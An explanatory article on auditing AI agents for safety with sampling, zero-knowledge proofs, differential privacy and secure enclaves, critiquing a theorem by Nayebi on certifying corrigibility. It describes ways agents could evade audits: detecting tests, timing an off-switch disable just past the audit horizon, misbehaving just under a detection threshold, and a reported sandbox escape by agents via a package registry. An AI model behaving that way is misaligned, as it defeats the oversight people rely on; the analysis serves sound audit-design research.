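# Auditing AI safety properties without exposing weights or user data: randomised checking, zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy

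## What an audit has to establish and what each side wants to keep secret

An AI audit is an outside examination of an AI model or the company that builds it. The auditor wants evidence that the model behaves safely. The provider, which holds the model and makes a claim about it, wants to keep the model's weights secret. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Users want their conversations with the model to stay private. Three tools from computer science could reconcile these aims. The auditor can test a random sample of the model's behaviour and reason statistically about the rest. The provider can give a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that a statement about the hidden model is true and reveals nothing else. Anyone who publishes figures about users can add noise under the rules of differential privacy, which limit what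 the figures disclose about any one person. Secure enclaves, processor environments that the machine's operator cannot read, use hardware to achieve some of the same aims.

In November 2026, the need for evidence conflicted with a company's wish for secrecy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that estimate because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information.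 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted material was confidential and could help rival developers move faster.

METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended on it significantly. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the redactions are, but have to trust METR's account of what they contained. A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

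Cryptography could have helped with only part of this. Anthropic could in principle have proved that a stated calculation, run on hidden data, gives the published figure. But the proof would be valid even if the logs were falsified, and no proof can cover an interview. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a machine cannot certify a judgement about what evidence means. More broadly, the tools need structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies do not make such claims.

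### Who holds which secret

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines the conflict by what each side wants to hide and what it needs to learn from the other. A privacy problem exists when the auditor needs to learn something the provider wants to hide. If the provider also needs to learn something the auditor wants to hide, the problem is mutual, and giving the auditor more access does not solve it.

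Providers most want to protect their weights, because training them is expensive and anyone who copies them has the whole model. Next come their methods: the architecture (how the network's parts fit together), the training techniques and the procedures for generating answers. A competitor who learns these can get the same performance from less computing power, which is the worry behind the METR redactions. Providers also guard details of their safety measures, because knowing how a filter works makes it easier to get around. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for withholding information from the public: some could help malicious actors, and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive.

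Secrets given to a trusted auditor can still leak. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, distinguishes black-box access (the auditor sends questions and reads answers), grey-box access (the auditor also sees some internal signals) and white-box access (the auditor sees weights, architecture, training data and documentation). It describes a standoff in which developers restrict access for fear of leaks, and evaluators then lack the information for a proper assessment. Two incidents at the evaluator METR give this fear some basis. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) discloses that attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in March 2026, and that in May others tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that no sensitive information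 got out, and calls both incidents near-misses.

The auditor mainly needs to keep the test itself secret. If the questions end up in training data, a good score no longer shows that the model can handle unfamiliar cases. Some questions, such as those on cyberattacks, are also dangerous in themselves. Yet auditors usually reach a model through the provider's servers, where the provider could log everything. Bucknall and colleagues cite the makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark, who tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" question set and held back the fully private one. The provider also has a legitimate reason to watch, since it wants to know that the auditor is staying within the agreed bounds.

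Users have no say in the audit. An auditor has good reason to want their conversations, which are the most direct evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use, but those conversations contain medical questions, legal troubles and job applications. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which some ChatGPT users accidentally published their sessions. A journalist identified one of them, who had asked for help with a résumé, and reported that the person did not get the job.

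### A claim that a single run can refute

A safety property states that a specified bad event never happens. For example, an agent, an AI model that acts in a sequence of steps, might be required never to disable its own off-switch. If a log shows the agent disabling the switch at step 412, it has violated the requirement, whatever it does afterwards. A requirement that the agent eventually obey a shutdown request is not a safety property, because no finite log can show a violation. However long the agent has stalled, it might still comply at the next step.

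An auditor cannot watch an agent forever, so the audit needs a finite horizon, a limit fixed in advance on how many steps it covers. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, the claim is that the agent does not disable the switch at any step from 1 to 1,000. Because models choose their actions partly at random and their surroundings vary, the useful quantity is the violation probability, the chance that one run triggers the bad event within the horizon. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of disabling the switch at each step, independently of the other steps. The violation probability is then about 0.1 per cent over 1,000 steps and about 63 per cent over a million. A clean result for the short horizon is therefore true but provides little evidence about an agent that runs for months.

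The definition of the bad event matters as much as the horizon. At step 990, an agent might write a script that disables the switch at step 1,100, or persuade a technician to do so. Whether either act counts as a violation depends on how people defined the bad event before the audit began.

An auditor who samples runs is carrying out a randomised algorithm. In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, the yes-or-no problems that such algorithms solve efficiently form the class BPP, short for bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time. A problem is in BPP if some algorithm that uses random coin flips answers correctly on every input with probability at least 2/3, where the probability depends only on the coin flips, and the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The 2/3 is a convention, because repeating the algorithm k times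 and taking the majority answer pushes the chance of error below e^(−k/18), so 250 repetitions bring it under one in a million.

If the pass mark is a violation probability of 5 per cent, a modest number of sampled runs cannot reliably distinguish an agent at 4.99 per cent from one at 5.01. Theorists therefore often assume a promise gap, meaning that the violation probability is either below one value, say 1 per cent, or above a clearly higher one, say 5 per cent. The audit does not check this assumption. If an agent's violation probability is 3 per cent, the procedure still returns an answer, but the guarantee does not cover it.

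### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is the digital version of a sealed envelope. The provider combines the weights with a random value, then computes and publishes a short fingerprint of the result. The commitment is hiding if the fingerprint reveals nothing about the weights, and binding if the provider cannot later find different weights that match it. Without the random value, the commitment would not be hiding, because an auditor who suspected that the provider's model was a copy of a freely available one could fingerprint the public weights and compare.

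A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an audit, the provider is the prover and the auditor is the verifier. For example, suppose Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. Ben shows her one ball in each hand, puts both behind his back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna then says whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times.

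If the balls do differ, Anna is right every time. This property is called completeness, meaning that an honest prover with a true statement succeeds. If the balls are the same colour, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times is less than one in a million. This is soundness, meaning that a false statement passes only with negligible probability. Ben never learns which ball is red. He knew the right answer in each round before Anna gave it, so he could have written the whole record of the game himself. Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge if the verifier, given only that the statement is true, could have produced everything it sees without the prover.

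For an AI model, the statement might be "I know weights that match this published commitment, and on this input they give this output." The weights and the random value are the witness, the secret information that makes the statement true. As Allen and colleagues explain, modern systems replace the rounds of questions with one short proof, which the auditor can check far faster than rerunning the model. The soundness of these systems assumes that the prover cannot break the underlying cryptography. Without the commitment, a provider could pick whichever weights suited each question, and every proof would still be valid. The computation needed to make these proofs limits their use. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for a recent system.

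### Differential privacy

Suppose an auditor wants to publish how many users saw the agent resist a shutdown request last month. An exact count looks harmless, but someone who already knows about every user except one can subtract and learn about the last. Differential privacy blocks this by adding randomness to the answer. Let M be the randomised procedure that produces the published figure, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

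Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In words, one person's data can raise the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small slack δ. With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65. For n users, δ should be far smaller than 1/n, because a procedure that publishes the entire record of one randomly chosen user satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

The standard way to publish a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise based on the count's sensitivity, the most that one person's data can change it. If each user counts at most once, the sensitivity is 1. The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero, and its scale is the sensitivity divided by ε. One person's data shifts the peak by at most 1, which changes the height of the curve at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires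 when δ = 0. At ε = 0.5 the scale is 2 and the noise stays within 6 of zero about 95 per cent of the time, so a true count of 130 would usually be published as a number between 124 and 136, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

If the auditor instead counts conversations, with up to 40 from each user, the sensitivity is 40, the noise scale is 80, and the noise can easily exceed the count. Each published figure also adds to the privacy loss, so k figures at ε each can bring the total to kε. Differential privacy restricts only what the published result reveals, so whoever computes the figure still sees the raw conversations.

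### Secure enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave protects a computation from the machine around it, including the operating system and the administrator who controls it. It also provides attestation, in which the processor measures the code it has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote auditor checks the signature, compares the measurement with code that both sides have inspected, and only then sends test questions through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. The provider sends in its weights the same way, so neither side needs to see the other's secret. Evaluators of a Google Gemini model tried an arrangement like this in 2026.

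Enclaves add little overhead; Allen and colleagues cite less than 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion weights. But both sides must trust the hardware. Current server designs are not intended to resist an attacker with physical access, and some encrypt identical data to identical ciphertext, which researchers have exploited by tapping the memory connection. The manufacturer could also, in principle, sign false reports. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on verifying AI development, notes that present systems are also typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

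None of the tools covers every secret.

| Secret | Random sampling | Zero-knowledge proof | Differential privacy | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's weights | Auditor does not need them, though detailed outputs can leak facts about the model | Hides them | No protection | Hides them while the hardware holds |
| Provider's architecture and methods | Auditor does not need them | Hides only what the proved statement leaves out; the architecture is often part of it | No protection | Can hide them, but the auditor then has less code to inspect |
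| Auditor's test questions | No protection: they pass through the provider's servers | No protection in the usual design: the provider needs them to compute the proof | No protection | Hides them from the provider if the inspected code does not leak them |
| Users' conversations | No protection if the samples are real conversations | Can hide them from the auditor, not from a provider that computes the proof | Limits what published figures reveal about one person | Hides them from the operator; results that leave the enclave can still reveal them |

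The row for test questions has the fewest entries. Bucknall and colleagues criticise this gap, noting that the zero-knowledge auditing schemes they reviewed assume the provider can see the entire audit. An audit can combine tools to protect users' conversations, using an enclave to keep the raw text from the operator and differential privacy to limit what the published total reveals.

### Three questions to keep apart

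An auditor who receives a score wants to know that the stated model, given the stated questions, produced the answers behind it. Zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves address this. So does recomputation, in which someone with access to the weights reruns a sample of inputs and compares the outputs. However, *AViD Workshop 2026* explains that an honest rerun may not match, because adding the same numbers in a different order on a graphics chip can change the result.

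An audit has to establish that the tested behaviour represents behaviour in deployment. This can fail even when the instruments are accurate and the system in use is the one that passed. Bucknall and colleagues use Volkswagen's diesel cars as an analogy. Software in the cars recognised the official emissions test from cues such as speed and the position of the steering wheel, and the emission controls underperformed the rest of the time. An AI developer would not need to build a detector, since it usually knows when a test is taking place. Cryptography can do little to solve this problem. If the auditor tests the agent in 10,000 simulated runs where the off-switch is out of reach, even a flawless proof of the results would not show what the agent does when it can reach the switch. Whether the results represent deployment depends on how the auditor chose the test situations and on whether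 they resemble the ones the agent will meet.

An audit has to establish that the deployed model is the one that was tested. A provider has a commercial motive to submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more obliging one. Evaluators also often ask for a version without safeguards, which no customer will use, to find the upper limit of a model's dangerous abilities. A commitment to the tested weights gives later checks something to compare against, but it doesn't prove which model the provider runs afterwards. That requires linking each answer users receive to the commitment. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system with which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. The provider could still change how the agent behaves without changing the weights, by giving it new standing instructions,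 a different filter or a tool that can reach the off-switch, so the commitment has to cover those as well.

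## Nayebi's theorem: checking safety over a fixed number of steps by sampling

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, states a theorem that combines random sampling, zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy. Most of the paper is about designing a corrigible agent, one that lets people correct it and switch it off. Nayebi adapts the definition from a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, does not stop people from pressing the off-switch, does not press the switch itself or get others to press it, and builds only successors that also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise it carries out its task.

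Nayebi's design gives the agent five goals, ranked so that no gain in the task can outweigh access to the off-switch. A hacker could overwrite those goals, so an auditor needs a way to check an agent that may have been altered. Proposition 4 of the paper shows that no general method exists for checks without a time limit. Proposition 5, the theorem about audits, covers checks over a fixed number of steps.

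### Without a time limit, no algorithm can decide

Let A be an agent and E its environment, both written as programs, and let B be any behaviour that breaks the corrigibility conditions. Nayebi defines the set

EVERBAD = {⟨A, E⟩ : Pr[A in E ever triggers B] > 0},

which contains every agent-environment pair with some chance of a violation at some time. Proposition 4 states that no algorithm that always finishes can decide, for every pair, whether it belongs to this set.

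The proof relies on the halting problem. Turing's theorem of 1936, in its modern form, states that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. An algorithm that decided EVERBAD would do exactly that:

1. Take any program P.
2. Build an agent that runs P internally, one step at a time, and does nothing else meanwhile. If P stops, the agent disables its off-switch. Pair it with an environment that does nothing.
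3. This agent commits a violation exactly if P stops.
4. Give the pair to the supposed algorithm. Its answer reveals whether P stops, which contradicts Turing's theorem.

The idea predates Nayebi's paper. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, credits Alfonseca and colleagues with an earlier reduction from halting to harm, and gives a version in which a program searches for the solution to a puzzle and opens a safe if it finds one. One such program searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote. The program passes every test of between 10 and a million steps, but certifying it as safe would mean proving the conjecture.

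One unsafe run refutes a safety claim, but no number of safe steps can confirm a claim that has no time limit. Kang and Kim (2026) show in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that better search does not change this. They consider an AI that proposes attacks on a program and a checker that tries them. A better AI finds more violations within a given budget, but for any computable way of proposing attacks and any computable budget, the search misses infinitely many unsafe programs.

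Proposition 4 is about all agents at once, so an auditor may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe. This is easy if nothing in the agent's code can reach the switch. Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that the hard cases are adversarial rather than typical, but adversarial cases are the relevant ones for Nayebi, who considers an agent that a hacker may have altered. Nayebi sees three responses: restrict audits to agents simple enough to decide, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on incentives, detection and response. Proposition 5 is an attempt at a statistical guarantee.

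### The finite-horizon claim and its sampling test

If the horizon is a finite number of steps, H, and neither the agent nor the environment makes random choices, the auditor can find out whether a violation occurs within the horizon by running the agent once for H steps. Pérez-Acle proves that there is no general shortcut, because any checker that is always right must run for essentially the whole time limit on some program. An agent that makes random choices is harder to check. If it flips one coin per step, a horizon of 1,000 steps allows 2^1000 (about 10^301) different runs, which is too many to try, and the violation might occur in only one of them.

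Nayebi offers Proposition 5 as a way around this cost. Fix privacy parameters ε, above 0 and at most 1, and δ, between 0 and 1/2. Let L be the length of the agent and environment when written out as one string, and let the horizon H be at most polynomial in L, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Define

SAFE_H = {⟨A, E⟩ : Pr[A in E triggers B within H steps] = 0}.

Nayebi claims that if a differentially private mechanism answers each statistical query, then SAFE_H is in both BPP and SZK, and the auditor runs in time polynomial in L, 1/ε and log(1/δ). BPP is the class of problems that efficient randomised algorithms can decide, and SZK is the class of problems with statistical zero-knowledge proofs. Nayebi derives membership in SZK from membership in BPP, so both depend on the sampling argument.

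The definition requires a probability of exactly zero, so an agent that disables its switch in one run out of 10^30 is outside the set, and a correct algorithm has to reject it.

The proof uses this algorithm:

1. Simulate the agent in its environment for H steps, with fresh random choices.
2. Record 1 if a violation occurred and 0 if not.
3. Repeat this for n independent runs, where n is proportional to log(2/δ)/ε².
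4. Average the records to get an estimate of the violation probability p.
5. Output "safe" if the estimate is below 1/4 and "unsafe" otherwise.

The proof also adds random noise to each record to support the privacy claims. The auditor needs more runs because of the noise, but it averages to zero and so does not affect the objections below.

### An error bound that is too loose, and agents that pass anyway

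Nayebi shows that, except with probability δ, the estimate lies within 1/2 of the true violation probability p. This bound is too loose for a cutoff of 1/4 between "safe" and "unsafe". It allows an estimate of 0.4 for a perfectly safe agent (p = 0), which would produce the output "unsafe", and an estimate of 0.2 for an agent with p = 0.7, which would produce the output "safe". The bound guarantees the right output only for agents that misbehave in at least three-quarters of their runs.

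The auditor can easily repair this fault by taking enough runs to bring the error below 1/4. The estimate for a safe agent then stays under the cutoff, and the estimate for any agent with p of at least 1/2 stays above it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, gives the number of runs needed. For n independent records between 0 and 1, the chance that their average differs from its expected value by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). Without noise, and with at most a 1 per cent chance of failure, keeping the error below 1/2 requires 11 runs and keeping it below 1/4 requires 43. Nayebi's formula for the number of runs does not specify constant factors, so it still holds after the repair.

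The repaired proof covers agents with p = 0 and agents with p of at least 1/2, but not those in between. An agent that disables its off-switch in 10 per cent of runs does not belong to SAFE_H, but its estimated p will usually be close to 0.1, well under the cutoff. It passes more than 99 per cent of the time with 43 runs, and more runs make this error more likely. With 1,000 runs, its chance of failing is less than one in a billion billion.

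The auditor could lower the cutoff to 5 per cent, which would catch this agent but pass one that misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs. Rejecting any agent with even one violation in the sample would fit the definition better, but an agent that misbehaves once in 10^30 runs would still pass, because no feasible sample would include the violation.

### An agent that is safe only if a formula has no solution

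No efficient method is likely to decide SAFE_H as Nayebi defines it, even if the auditor reads the agent's code, which sampling does not require. The reason comes from the satisfiability problem, a standard problem in complexity theory.

A formula in this problem is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. Take the conditions "x or y", "not x, or y" and "not y". The third requires y to be false, so x must be true to meet the first, but then the second fails. No choice of truth values meets all three, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Without "not y", any choice with y true would work. Anyone can check a formula this small by hand, but m variables allow 2^m choices, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm that works for every formula.

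For any formula with m variables, we can build an agent that flips m coins to pick a truth value for each variable and checks whether the values satisfy the formula. If they do, it disables its off-switch. Otherwise, it does nothing. This takes polynomially many steps. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the agent never disables its off-switch, so the violation probability is zero. If some choice of values satisfies the formula, the violation probability is at least 1/2^m. The agent therefore belongs to SAFE_H exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

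An efficient randomised algorithm for SAFE_H would thus also decide satisfiability, since one could build the agent, run the algorithm and reverse its answer. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that every problem in NP (the yes-or-no problems where a proposed solution is easy to check) can be translated efficiently into a question about whether some formula is satisfiable. Taken literally, Proposition 5 would therefore put all of NP inside BPP, which would break the cryptography that practical commitments and zero-knowledge proofs rely on.

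The example does not strictly refute the proposition, because nobody has proved that NP is not contained in BPP. But complexity theorists overwhelmingly believe that NP is not contained in BPP, and Nayebi's sampling algorithm is certainly not a way to solve NP problems. With 100 variables and one satisfying assignment, the probability of a violation is about 8 × 10^−31, so a billion runs would almost certainly miss the violation. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) uses a similar reduction to show that certifying that no prompt makes a system leak is as hard as certifying that a formula is unsatisfiable.

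For small systems, a prover can certify that the probability of a violation is exactly zero. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) describes a task where a prover certifies that a digital circuit cannot reach a bad output within a fixed number of steps. The method reverses the construction above. A program copies each of the circuit's memory bits for every time step, then writes a formula whose solutions are the runs that reach the bad output. The prover supplies a step-by-step proof that the formula has no solution, and a separate program checks the proof. If the checker and the translation into a formula are correct, an accepted proof rules out every violating run within that number of steps, however rare. The circuits in this task are small queues, with 4 or 5 places over 20 to 23 steps in one version and 10 to 12 places over 28 to 32 steps in another. No known method keeps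 such proofs short for every formula, and a model with billions of weights would produce a much larger formula.

### The version that holds

The sampling argument does work under a promise gap, with the agent's violation probability either at most α or at least some larger value β. Assume also that a computer can simulate each step, and recognise a violation, in time polynomial in L. The auditor simulates

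n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / (β − α)²

independent runs of H steps and outputs "safe" exactly if the share of runs with a violation is below the midpoint, (α + β)/2. The output is then correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

An error occurs only if the estimate misses the true value by at least half the gap in one particular direction. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this to e^(−n(β − α)²/2), which is at most δ for the stated n. The total work is n times H times the work for one step. It is polynomial if H is polynomial, the gap is at least 1 divided by some polynomial in L, and δ is fixed. Such problems belong to the class promise-BPP, in which the algorithm has to be right only on inputs that satisfy the assumption.

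With α at 1 per cent and both β and δ at 5 per cent, the formula gives 3,745 runs. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number needed when probabilities are small, and an exact binomial calculation reduces it to a few hundred.

If α is zero, the auditor can reject the agent at the first violation. A safe agent always passes. An agent with a violation probability of at least β passes all n runs with probability at most (1 − β)^n, which is no more than δ once n reaches ln(1/δ)/β. If β is 1 per cent and δ is 5 per cent, 300 runs are enough.

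The agent built around a formula does not contradict this result, because it can break the promise. With 100 variables, its violation probability may be far below any β that an auditor could feasibly test. Even if the agent guesses again at every step, 1,000 guesses have a probability below 10^−27 of succeeding when only one choice satisfies the formula.

The promise changes what the audit certifies. Nayebi's set contains agents that never commit a violation within the horizon, whereas the repaired test separates agents that rarely or never commit one from agents that often do. A hacker who knows the auditor's β can alter the agent to misbehave at a rate slightly below β, where the guarantee no longer applies.

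### What clean runs support

If n independent runs show no violation, an auditor can put an upper bound on the violation probability p without assuming a gap. The chance of such a result is (1 − p)^n. At 95 per cent confidence, the auditor can rule out every p for which this chance is below 5 per cent. Since −ln(0.05) is close to 3, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

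The 95 per cent confidence level describes how reliably the procedure catches bad agents. An agent whose violation probability is above the bound would complete n runs without a violation less than 5 per cent of the time. The chance that a particular agent that passes is below the bound also depends on how common bad agents were before the test, so it need not be 95 per cent.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on violation probability | Chance of missing a 1-in-100 failure | Chance of missing a 1-in-a-million failure |
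|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 74% | 99.997% |
| 300 | about 1% | 5% | 99.97% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | less than one in a trillion | 99.7% |
| 300,000 | about 0.001% | practically zero | 74% |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | practically zero | 5% |

An auditor with 3,000 clean runs has good evidence against a failure that occurs once in 100 runs, but almost none against one that occurs once in a million. If customers start 10 million runs a day, the rarer failure will occur about ten times daily. The auditor would need about 3 million clean runs to support a bound of one in a million. The rule treats each run as a single pass-or-fail trial, even if the task has several stages.

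### What "polynomial time" assumes about the environment

Nayebi counts each run as at most H simulator steps, but limiting the number of steps does not limit the computation inside each one. Suppose that in its first step an agent runs a program P to the end and then disables the off-switch. It commits a violation in that step if and only if P halts, so the halting problem arises again even with a horizon of one. The repaired theorem therefore needs a time limit for each step. A language model that writes text can easily meet this limit, because each token (a word or piece of a word) takes a bounded amount of computation. If the agent can also run code, the auditor has to cut off any call that takes too long.

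The environment is a bigger problem, because the theorem treats it as a program that the auditor can restart at will with fresh random choices. Real agents deal with websites, other software and people, including whoever might press the off-switch, and nobody has a complete program for those. The auditor has to use a simplified simulation instead, so the guarantee covers only how the agent behaves in that simulation.

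Kang and Kim discuss a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents got out through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access. According to OpenAI's report, the environment had passed testing and validation, but the agents chained several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A simulator that represented the registry as a plain store of files would have contained no way out, so no number of clean runs in it would have provided evidence about the escape.

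The auditor also has to recognise a violation from the record of a run, which is not possible for some of Nayebi's conditions. One forbids any move that raises the expected loss of human control above what doing nothing would produce. This compares averages over possible futures, which an auditor cannot do from one run. Another requires every sub-agent that the agent creates to obey the rules in all future rounds, including those after the horizon. The proof requires each run to be scored 0 or 1, so an auditor would have to replace such conditions with events visible in the record, such as the agent disabling the switch.

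Even where all these assumptions hold, a polynomial-time algorithm can still require a lot of computation. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, L is at least 128 billion bits, so an algorithm that takes L² steps would need more than 10^22 steps. The sampling test requires far less computation, because each run takes about as much as operating the agent for H steps.

### Later versions

Nayebi revised the paper in November 2025. The July abstract described an "implementable framework". The revised abstract describes a "complete formal solution" to corrigibility in the off-switch game, a standard model of an agent that a person can shut down, and keeps the claim about certifying safety over a finite horizon. In the workshop proceedings of February 2026, Nayebi repeats Proposition 5 with a violation probability of exactly zero and membership in both BPP and SZK, and refers readers to the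 extended version for all proofs. Nayebi also adds the caution that the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs". There seems to be no published reply to the proposition.

In slides for the workshop, Nayebi recommends repeated polynomial-time audits. This is reasonable if the auditor reports an upper bound on the probability of a violation instead of declaring the agent "safe". But repeated audits cover a longer period only if each one starts from the state the agent has reached in use. An agent that counts its steps and disables the switch at step H + 1 passes every audit that restarts it from the beginning.

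## What the same theorem shows about zero knowledge and differential privacy

Proposition 5 also claims zero knowledge, which would protect the provider's weights, and differential privacy, which would protect the people in the user logs. According to Nayebi, the safety check reveals "nothing beyond the single bit", safe or unsafe, so the provider does not have to show the auditor its weights or anyone's raw logs. Nayebi argues for both properties in Appendix G. The zero-knowledge argument satisfies the formal definition, but the auditor still has the weights. Differential privacy protects people here only under conditions that the proposition does not state.

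### A proof in which the provider sends nothing

In Nayebi's zero-knowledge protocol, the provider sends no messages. The auditor picks random numbers, publishes them, simulates the runs by itself and reaches a verdict. The only record of the exchange is the list of random numbers.

The protocol is zero-knowledge because a simulator can imitate this record by picking random numbers. The simulator is an efficient procedure that knows the statement but never talks to the prover. Its records have exactly the same distribution as real ones, so no one could tell them apart even with unlimited computing power, which is more than statistical zero knowledge requires. Soundness comes from the sampling test, and the provider cannot cheat because it does nothing in the protocol.

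The same argument works for every problem in BPP. Suppose the prover claims that a particular 300-digit number is prime. The verifier can test this efficiently without the prover's help, so the empty conversation is a zero-knowledge proof that the number is prime. It does not keep the number secret, since the verifier needs the number to run the test.

In Nayebi's protocol, the agent takes the place of that number. *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (Goldreich and Krawczyk, 1996) defines interactive proofs with a common input that the prover and verifier share, and the simulator receives it too. Zero knowledge limits only what the verifier learns beyond that input. In the game with the coloured balls, Ben held both balls throughout, and the proof hid only which one was red. The input in Proposition 5 is a full description of the agent and its environment. For a language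 model, that includes every weight, so the auditor has the weights before the protocol starts.

The auditor could leave the weights with the provider and request the runs over the internet, as in ordinary black-box testing. This keeps the weights secret, but the provider could answer with a different model, so the auditor would lose the soundness that came from running the test itself.

The zero-knowledge claim has the same flaw as the sampling argument. Because SAFE_H requires a violation probability of exactly zero, deciding it is at least as hard as certifying that a formula has no solution. If a problem that hard had statistical zero-knowledge proofs, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of ever larger complexity classes built on NP, would collapse to a finite level. Most complexity theorists believe it does not collapse. The empty proof therefore works only for the repaired proposition,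 which has a promise gap.

### The theorem that Nayebi cites

Nayebi credits the protocol to a "compiler" by Goldreich and Krawczyk that turns any BPP procedure into a zero-knowledge proof. Cryptographers usually read this result as a limit on what zero-knowledge proofs can do. Theorem 6.1 of Goldreich and Krawczyk's paper states that a problem has a certain kind of zero-knowledge proof if and only if it is in BPP. In this kind of proof, the number of messages stays constant as the input grows, and the verifier uses public coins, meaning that its messages are its coin flips and it keeps no secrets from the prover. The theorem also assumes black-box simulation, where one simulator works for every verifier by sending it messages and reading the replies, without looking inside it.

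The "if" half is the empty conversation, which needs no compiler. The "only if" half took the work. Goldreich and Krawczyk turn the simulator into a procedure that decides the problem without a prover:

1. Run the simulator on the input. Whenever it expects a message from the verifier, give it random coin flips.
2. Accept the input if the simulator produces a conversation that would convince the real verifier.

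This succeeds with appreciable probability for a true statement, because the simulator has to imitate successful conversations. It almost never succeeds for a false statement, because otherwise a cheating prover could run the simulator and use its output to fool the verifier, contradicting soundness. Repeating the procedure makes the answer reliable, so the problem is in BPP.

An audit protocol with a few public-coin messages and a black-box simulator therefore works only for problems in BPP, which the auditor could have solved from the input alone. The provider's help might still save the auditor some time.

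A proof system can avoid the limit if the verifier keeps its coin flips secret, as Ben does when he swaps the balls behind his back. If he announced each flip, Anna could pass every round with two identical balls. Goldreich and Kahan's *How To Construct Constant-Round Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems for NP* uses secret coins to build constant-round proofs for every problem in NP. The construction assumes that certain cryptographic functions exist, which they do if factoring large numbers of a certain form is infeasible. Many of today's one-message proofs avoid the limit in another way. The prover computes the verifier's coin flips with a hash function, a public function whose outputs look random, and the security argument lets the simulator choose that function's outputs.

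### A statement that hides the weights

To keep the weights from the auditor, the provider has to move them out of the shared input and into the witness. The statement could take this form:

- Public: a commitment c, the architecture F, a simulated environment E, the horizon H, random seeds s₁ to sₙ and a limit k.
- Witness: the weights θ and the random value r that went into the commitment.
- Claim: c = Commit(θ, r), and when F runs in E with weights θ and seeds s₁ to sₙ, at most k of the n runs contain a violation within H steps.

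Each seed fixes all the random choices in one run, which makes the run deterministic. Anyone with the witness could check the claim by repeating the runs, so it is an NP statement of the kind that Goldreich and Kahan's proofs cover. An auditor without the weights needs the provider's proof. If the provider cannot influence the seeds, the auditor can apply the same statistics to the proved results as to its own runs.

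The proof must show that the provider knows the witness, which is stronger than showing that one exists. With some commitment schemes, every possible set of weights matches c for some value of r, so proving that a witness exists would show only that some possible model passes the test. *ZKBoost* (2026) uses the stronger form in a system for proving how a provider trained a model made of decision trees. The witness contains both the training data and the model, and the proof shows that a given training algorithm produces that model from that data. An auditor of behaviour would instead need a proof about test runs.

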